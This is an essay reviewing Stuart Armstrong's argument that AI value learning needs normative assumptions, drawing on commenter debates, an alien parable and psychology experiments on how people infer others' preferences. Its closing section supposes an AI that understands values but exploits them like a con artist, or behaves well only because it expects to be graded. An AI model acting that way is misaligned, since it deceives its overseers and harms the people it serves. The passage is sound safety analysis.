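That reply comes close to the commenter's own position, because a label is a normative assumption. Footage of a woman putting on her boots and setting off is consistent with her wanting a walk, but also with her hating walks and always failing to avoid them. Whoever labels the clip "wants to take a walk" adds information that is not in the footage. Armstrong later described the assumptions an AI needs as what computer scientists call labelled data. In *Is my result wrong*, he says that in many of his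 disputes he argues that B does not follow without A, someone answers that A is obviously true, and both go on to accept A and B. He sees little point in arguing further.

Armstrong and the commenter still disagree about how much a learner needs besides the labels. The commenter noted that the learning method matters less as the number of labelled examples grows, and that if every case were labelled, the system could just look up the answer. But an AI would have to act in situations that nobody has labelled, where the learning method matters a great deal. Armstrong has not shown that a general-purpose learner would go wrong there without a copy of the human module. The commenter claimed overlap only for cases far from the edges, and an AI powerful enough to change how people live could produce many edge cases.

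### Could a clever outsider learn to read people?

Armstrong had argued that an AI can't safely ask people for guidance unless it already understands a good deal about how they think, since otherwise it will misread the answers. Rohin Shah doubted this. He replied that a human who wanted to help an alien would make some mistakes, but presumably not catastrophic ones. The helper's first job would be to learn how alien minds work, and to be very conservative until then. Even given the theorem, Shah found it surprising that a very intelligent helper might be unable to learn this.

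Armstrong answered with a story in which an alien tries to understand humans. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and different things when emotional than when calm. Among her own species, sincere statements are the public and emotional ones, so she assumes the same of humans and then finds plenty of support for this assumption.

| What people do | How the alien interprets it |
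|---|---|
| Praise the powerful in public and mock them in private | They mean the praise, since they also act servilely; the mockery may be a bonding ritual |
| Write calmly that strong emotion is authentic | Even when insincere, people sometimes let the truth slip |
| Tell her calmly and privately that she is wrong | They are observing a social convention, so she politely agrees |
| Tell her the same thing publicly and with passion | They are putting on a show of a calm opinion, so it doesn't count |

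In the third row, her polite agreement delays everyone, because it makes people think they have succeeded. Once they notice that they haven't, they decide, calmly and in private, to correct her with a passionate public speech. The speech comes out oddly, and other people are contradicting it in public, so she adds to her theory that emotional public statements of calm private opinions are insincere. Armstrong points out that this is roughly true, since people did stage those speeches for her benefit. The addition still makes her theory worse and harder to correct.

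Several readers were unconvinced. One was surprised by the alien's confidence and expected her to be too uncertain to act. Armstrong agreed that the question was interesting, but replied that she might predict human behaviour very well, in which case only the right kind of philosophical doubt would make her hesitate. Another reader rejected the answer presented as correct because, in their experience, people sometimes use strong emotion to say what they would otherwise hold back. If humans can't agree on which kind of speech is sincere, the example is awkward for a proposal that depends on their agreement.

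Others suggested that the alien could pick a fact that people have a motive to lie about and check whether their public or private statements match it. Armstrong replied that the experimental psychologists who design such tests start with roughly the same theory of mind as everybody else. A reader who distrusted anything people say proposed watching how a species uses its energy, which is always scarce. Armstrong objected that an alien applying this to humans would see them miss countless chances to make money and conclude that they don't want to be rich. The reader might answer that people hadn't noticed the chances, but then the alien has to distinguish not noticing from not caring and from being unable to plan that far ahead, and each distinction needs another assumption.

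A reader of *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* observed that traders have long dealt successfully with distant civilisations, and that people learn to read animals fairly well once they are used to the animals' signals. Both observations give Shah some support, but foreign traders share the same human mental machinery, and animals' minds share some evolutionary ancestry with ours, so neither case is much like that of an AI.

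Shah's advice to be conservative is more useful than any of the tests. Suppose the alien gives a one in ten chance to the theory that calm, private speech is the sincere kind. More observation may never change that probability, because both theories can fit everything she sees. But she can still avoid doing anything that would be terrible if the less likely theory were true. This is often possible with two theories, but it gets harder as more theories remain plausible. If she can't rule out any, the regret theorem limits how much hedging can guarantee. Another reader pointed out that a few labelled examples of sincere speech would help far more, and Armstrong would call those assumptions. He leaves open whether the problem is solvable. A few assumptions and a lot of anthropology might be enough, but his story is a warning that an AI may need stronger assumptions than people expect.

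### Where human interpretation fails

Armstrong states some of the limits himself. In *Is my result wrong* he says that people's empathy and prediction modules work well only in typical situations, and will start to fail if people modify themselves at will, merge with AIs or create strange new beings. He considers the *Star Trek* universe more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slightly altered modern humans, but even seventh-century China is very typical in his view compared with what minds could be like. The modules also vary somewhat between people and cultures. Americans, for instance, tend to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians give more weight to circumstances.

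People also apply the modules to the wrong targets, and have attributed motives to the wind, the stars, the stock market and all sorts of animals. Armstrong says that someone with a weaker module would see fewer motives in the weather but would misread more people. He takes this trade-off as evidence that the module is a product of human evolution and could not come from pure logic. The commenter steve2152 thought that people partly choose when to use it. For example, a child empathises with a teddy bear because it is enjoyable, while a torturer finds empathy painful and soon stops. Either way, the designers of an AI with a copy of the module would have to supply a further assumption about when to apply it.

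The first limit could affect an ordinary product such as the clickbait detector. Its programmers can reliably judge what counts as clickbait among the kinds of article they know. Armstrong expects the detector to do badly on new kinds of article, and sometimes on new kinds of reader, because the programmers have given it their verdicts but not their ability to judge. He thinks programmers who understood this would build systems that generalised better.

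Armstrong's claim about poor generalisation was a prediction supported by an analogy. When a reader asked how he knew, he answered that chess masters had not found it easy to write chess programs, and that the resulting programs could not play other games. The reader thought a better comparison would be a system that learned to play teaching games of Go by watching a master play against students. Armstrong wondered how such a system would cope with situations that no master's game contains, such as a chess opponent who gives away a knight for nothing. They agreed that an experiment would be worthwhile.

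His later work tries to address this weakness. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he describes an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Because the word and the expression always match in training, the AI can't tell from the labels which one it should care about. If it later learns to change the writing, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two features no longer match and to generate several possible interpretations of its goal.

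The list of candidate features depends on human judgement. Armstrong gives the example of images that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could sort the images just as well by any of hundreds of others, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If it is then given unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately and that this is the distinction worth asking about. Unlabelled data can therefore show where a concept is ambiguous, but a person still has to say which meaning was intended.

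Armstrong says in the interview that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to find, so no theory guarantees that extending human concepts will succeed or that it will fail. He thinks the question is much more experimental than theoretical. His favourite example of success is the extension of the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which its drafters did not intend but which he thinks follows in a fairly straight line. The people who extended that concept all had human empathy modules, and it took them 144 years in the United States.

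## What experiments on people and on learning systems show

Armstrong supports his claim that people interpret one another alike with everyday examples, such as the man who goes red, shouts and hits you. Psychologists have gathered data on parts of this claim, but none of those discussed here set out to test Armstrong's proposal, and most published before he made it, so their results bear on it only indirectly. The results help answer three questions: whether observers agree with each other, whether they agree with the person they observe, and whether their agreement shows that they are right.

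### Agreement between observers

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students 47 cards. Each card showed a choice that a hypothetical person had made between bags of candy or, for about half of the students, between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy, X, or could tolerate a particular shock. Someone who takes a piece of X when the alternative is four other candies probably likes X, but someone who takes X and three other candies over a single candy may just want more candy.

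On average, a student's ranking correlated with the group's mean ranking at 0.90 for candy and 0.76 for shocks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two students will agree less with each other than with the mean, because averaging removes individual quirks. If the quirks are independent, the correlation between two students is roughly the square of these figures, or about 0.8 and 0.6. Random agents' rankings would have a correlation of about zero, so Armstrong is right that people agree far more than random agents would.

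But the students agreed about less than Armstrong needs. They were asked for evidence that someone liked X, which assumes that people tend to choose what they like. The cards also gave them no chance to spot a bias. Jern and colleagues came closer to studying error in another experiment, where 30 online participants treated a repeated choice as extra evidence of a preference. A person who always picks the best option would repeat the choice anyway, so the participants were not assuming that people choose perfectly. They allowed for slips or hidden reasons, which is different from recognising a systematic mistake.

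Agreement is also weaker across cultures. The contrast Armstrong mentions between American and Indian explanations of behaviour comes from a 1984 study by the psychologist Miller, who compared people in the United States with Hindus in India. A larger share of the Americans' explanations referred to someone's personality or attitudes instead of the situation. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on Miller's data, the gap was wider among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn part of the difference as they grow up. *Culture and Cause* reports a similar contrast between American and Chinese students, who differed over the causes of social events but not of physical ones.

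People in some cultures rarely explain behaviour by mental states, and in some cultures doing so is taboo, although Lavelle (2021) notes that people everywhere can tell intentional acts from unintentional ones. An AI that relied on what people say about each other's motives would have little evidence to learn from in such cultures.

Armstrong thinks people agree in how they interpret one another because natural selection gave them similar mental machinery. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review, describes a study of 1,116 five-year-old twins in which environment explained more of the variation in theory of mind than genes did. This suggests that much of the difference in people's ability to understand other minds comes from experience. The result is compatible with Armstrong's view, because twin studies only explain differences between people,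 and machinery that every child inherited would not contribute to those differences.

In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) offer a theory of how people come to agree in their interpretations of others. They start from a story that psychologists have long told to children. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a green one. Most people over four or five expect Maxi to look in the blue cupboard. But nothing in the story rules out that Maxi knows his mother likes to keep food in the green one, in which case he might look there first. People agree because they fill this gap with the same background assumptions.

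Maxi's mistakes raise the same difficulty. If he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an observer might call one of these preferences an error, but the rules of rationality don't determine which. Apperly and colleagues conclude that to read minds well, people must attribute thoughts and wishes that others, including Maxi, would find plausible. People learn to do this from one another, much as they learn what a group finds funny or rude.

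This theory would explain why adults who all understand beliefs and desires still differ in how well they read particular people. These differences persist and affect their social lives, and general intelligence does not fully account for them. On this theory, the differences depend on people's histories of interaction and on how easily people change their assumptions from one group to another. If the theory is right, an AI that copied one human empathy module would also have to learn whose assumptions apply where.

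### Agreement with the person observed

Observers may agree with each other and still misjudge the person they are watching. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining yourself in someone else's position helps you understand them. About two thirds of the 336 people surveyed beforehand expected that it would, but the experiments found no consistent evidence that it did.

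The last experiment used 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner prepared in one of several ways, then predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale.

| How the predictor prepared | Exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation with partner's answers | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any way they liked | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
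| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked the partner about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked the partner about all of them | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three answers right. The unaided partners did better than that, but in Armstrong's formula, what an onlooker concludes about K nearly equals what K concludes by looking inward, and a correlation of 0.50 is far from that. Predictors who thought they had more answers right were not reliably more accurate. Eyal and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed about everything.

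The test was harder than Armstrong's examples, because opinions about consumer matters are less visible than rage. Psychologists have little reason to test judgments as easy as recognizing that a man who hits you is angry. But an AI that helps run people's lives will face many questions more like the ones the couples answered than like whether that man is angry.

Asking their partners worked best for people, which supports Armstrong's use of brief questions to bring out partial preferences. The result is weaker evidence that an AI could simply ask, because the people asking already knew how to interpret their partner's replies. The couples who discussed half of the statements improved only on that half. The statements had little connection to one another, so knowing one answer did not help with the next.

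Conflict between groups can make observers misjudge motives in a predictable direction. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Love and Hate in Israel and Palestine*, 285 Americans rated on seven-point scales how much love or hate motivated their own party or the opposing one. Across the studies, people tended to attribute their own side's aggression to love of their group and the other side's to hatred of the enemy.

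In the American study, Democrats and Republicans showed the same pattern, according to the paper's *Supporting Information*. So people whose minds work in similar ways can agree with others on their own side but reach opposite conclusions from outsiders about their group. An AI that counted opinions would adopt the view of whichever group was larger.

Waytz and colleagues also found that paying people to judge the other side accurately reduced the bias. Some of the error therefore comes from a lack of effort or care, so an AI might learn more from judgements people make when they have a reason to be accurate.

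### When people agree and are wrong

Even when an observer and the person observed agree, both may be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 81 students to memorise pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

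Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to people who had not taken part and asked them how likely each word pair was to have an effect. Their judgements correlated positively with the students' own reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

The same thing happened with a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some of the 152 readers got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Readers of the shorter version predicted much the same effect.

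Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked what caused their own reaction apply a common-sense theory about what usually causes such reactions, rather than looking up the cause in memory. An observer can apply the same theory. If they are right, an onlooker's conclusion about a person could match the person's own perfectly, where Armstrong claims only an approximate match, without either of them having detected anything inside that person.

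Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also grant that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show people could never report accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique of their work, calls their review of earlier research selective and objects to their using the similarity between observers and participants as evidence that participants lack access to their own minds. Similarity alone can't show this, since two people may agree because both are right. In the word-pair study, however, observers and participants agreed and were wrong, which matters more for Armstrong's proposal.

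They were wrong about causes, which an experiment can check. Whether an influence counts as a bias is a different question, and one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies gives Armstrong some support on it. In it, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

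The glance suggests that people found it absurd to judge stockings by their place on a table. They seem to agree on what should affect a choice but to be poor at noticing when something else has affected it. A bystander who says that the wheel threw H off is making two claims, that the wheel changed the price and that this was a mistake. An AI should test the first claim by experiment and rely on people only for the second.

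### Programs that interpret choices

Jern and colleagues also wrote a program to predict the students' rankings. It assumes that each candy has a utility, a number for how much the chooser likes it, and that the utility of a bag is the sum of its contents. The probability of choosing bag j is

exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where U is the utility of a bag and the sum covers every bag on offer. Better bags are more likely choices, but never certain ones. The program then works backwards from a choice to the utilities that probably led to it.

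In Jern and colleagues' simplified example, each candy has a utility of either 1 or 2, with a 40 per cent chance of 2. When someone chooses candy X over A and B, the program raises the probability that X has a utility of 2 from 40 to about 56 per cent. If we put a minus sign in front of every utility in the formula, so that people tend to choose what they like least, the same choice lowers the probability to about 25 per cent. We can't tell from the choice which formula to use, and Jern and colleagues supplied that normative assumption when they wrote the program.

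With it, the program's rankings correlated with the students' mean rankings at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks, without being fitted to the students' answers. This supports Armstrong's hope that a short assumption can reproduce human judgements, at least for choices this simple.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second program on the students' rankings. It had no model of how people choose, but learned to weigh up to ten features of each card, such as how many candies the person had turned down. The researchers used 37 cards to train it, five to select the features and the last five to test it, and repeated this 500 times with different divisions of the cards. The average correlation on the test cards was 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks. A version with a better method of avoiding overfitting reached 0.85 and 0.88.

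The comparison bears on Armstrong's dispute with the commenter steve2152 over how much a learner needs besides labelled examples. The built-in assumption clearly helped with candy, but hardly at all with shocks once the learning method improved. Thirty-seven examples are very few, though. The test cards were also of the same kind as the training cards, so the results do not show how either program would do in a situation unlike any it had seen.

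Other researchers, including Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman in *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (2016), have built systematic error into such programs. Jern and colleagues cite that paper for its work on how adults allow for departures from the best choice when they interpret other people. A program can identify a mistake if it has the right background information. In an example from the philosopher de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If the program already has information that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably picked the wrong can, but someone must first have decided what counts as evidence that he hates them.

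### From known values to unknown ones

De Font-Reaulx focuses mainly on values that people never get a chance to show. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom but have never had to run away from one. We can predict that even strangers would hate it, because we know that they value their health and that scorpions threaten it. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could make the same kind of prediction if it learned why people value things, not only how much.

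The value of an outcome o to a person is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person for its own sake. Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her.

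An AI that recorded only the value of 6 might keep vaccinating Miriam after she learned that the vaccine didn't work. If it also recorded the reason, it would infer that the value had fallen to zero, and could predict that she would welcome other ways to avoid flu. The method could also apply to events that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe, since people would lose things they are already known to value.

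This is an argument, not an experiment, and it addresses only part of Armstrong's worry about unusual situations. It helps when the situation is new but people's basic values are familiar, and helps less if people alter themselves so much that those values change. The couples who learned nothing about the statements they hadn't discussed also show that some opinions can't be worked out from others. De Font-Reaulx's method extends a normative assumption to new cases but doesn't replace it. It also leaves open what an AI should do for a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

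### What a language model could learn from human writing

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. The text describes what people do and contains many judgements about why they do it. For example, novelists explain why a character shouts, and people write apologies for what they did when drunk. To predict how such a passage continues, a model has to predict the judgement.

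This could give an AI the shared assumptions without anyone having to write them down. The observer in the theorem sees K's behaviour (h_K in Armstrong's notation) but never an example of the right answer about K's preferences. A language model's training data contains many descriptions of behaviour paired with a human verdict, E_H(h_K). Getting from the description to the verdict is an ordinary prediction problem, and new examples can show whether the model has learned it. Predicting what the writers would say doesn't require knowing what they wanted or how rational they were. Designers make the normative assumption later, when they decide to treat the predicted verdicts as evidence of what K wants.

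The model would learn people's errors along with their assumptions. *Culture and Cause* reports that English-language newspapers attributed crimes more to the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers attributed the same crimes more to circumstances. A model trained mostly on English text might therefore favour explanations based on character. It could also learn to attribute hatred to a rival group, or to repeat the common-sense theories that misled Nisbett and Wilson's students. Text from many groups might let a model shift its assumptions as a skilled human mind reader does, but designers would still have to decide whose assumptions it should use for a given person.

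Familiar stories, such as the one about Maxi and his chocolate, are a poor test of what a model has learned, because they appear in so many books and papers that the model could answer correctly from memory. A better test would use new cases, including ones in which people make mistakes, and compare the model's answers with those of several groups of people and of the person concerned. It should also include cases on which people disagree, since a model that gave one confident answer there would have missed the disagreement.

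### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Even a model that passed every such test might not act on the values it had learned. A con artist has to understand what victims want in order to cheat them. An AI could likewise predict exactly what Miriam would say about flu and use the prediction to sell her a vaccine that doesn't work.

Training a model to predict text corrects its mistakes about what people value, because those mistakes lead to wrong predictions. A model that understands people's values but is indifferent to them doesn't make these errors, so the training doesn't correct its indifference. Developers therefore need further training to make the AI act on its understanding, for instance by rewarding it for treating people well.

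Optimists reply that developers control those rewards and can reward good conduct in as many examples as they like, so that bad conduct lowers the system's reward as much as a false belief does. This is a fair point about situations the developers can judge. But an AI with other goals that behaves well because it expects to be graded gets the same rewards as one that cares about people, and their behavior may differ only where nobody is grading.

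Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies here, with the AI in place of the person being observed. The assumptions people share about one another may be little help to the AI's developers, because the AI is not human.
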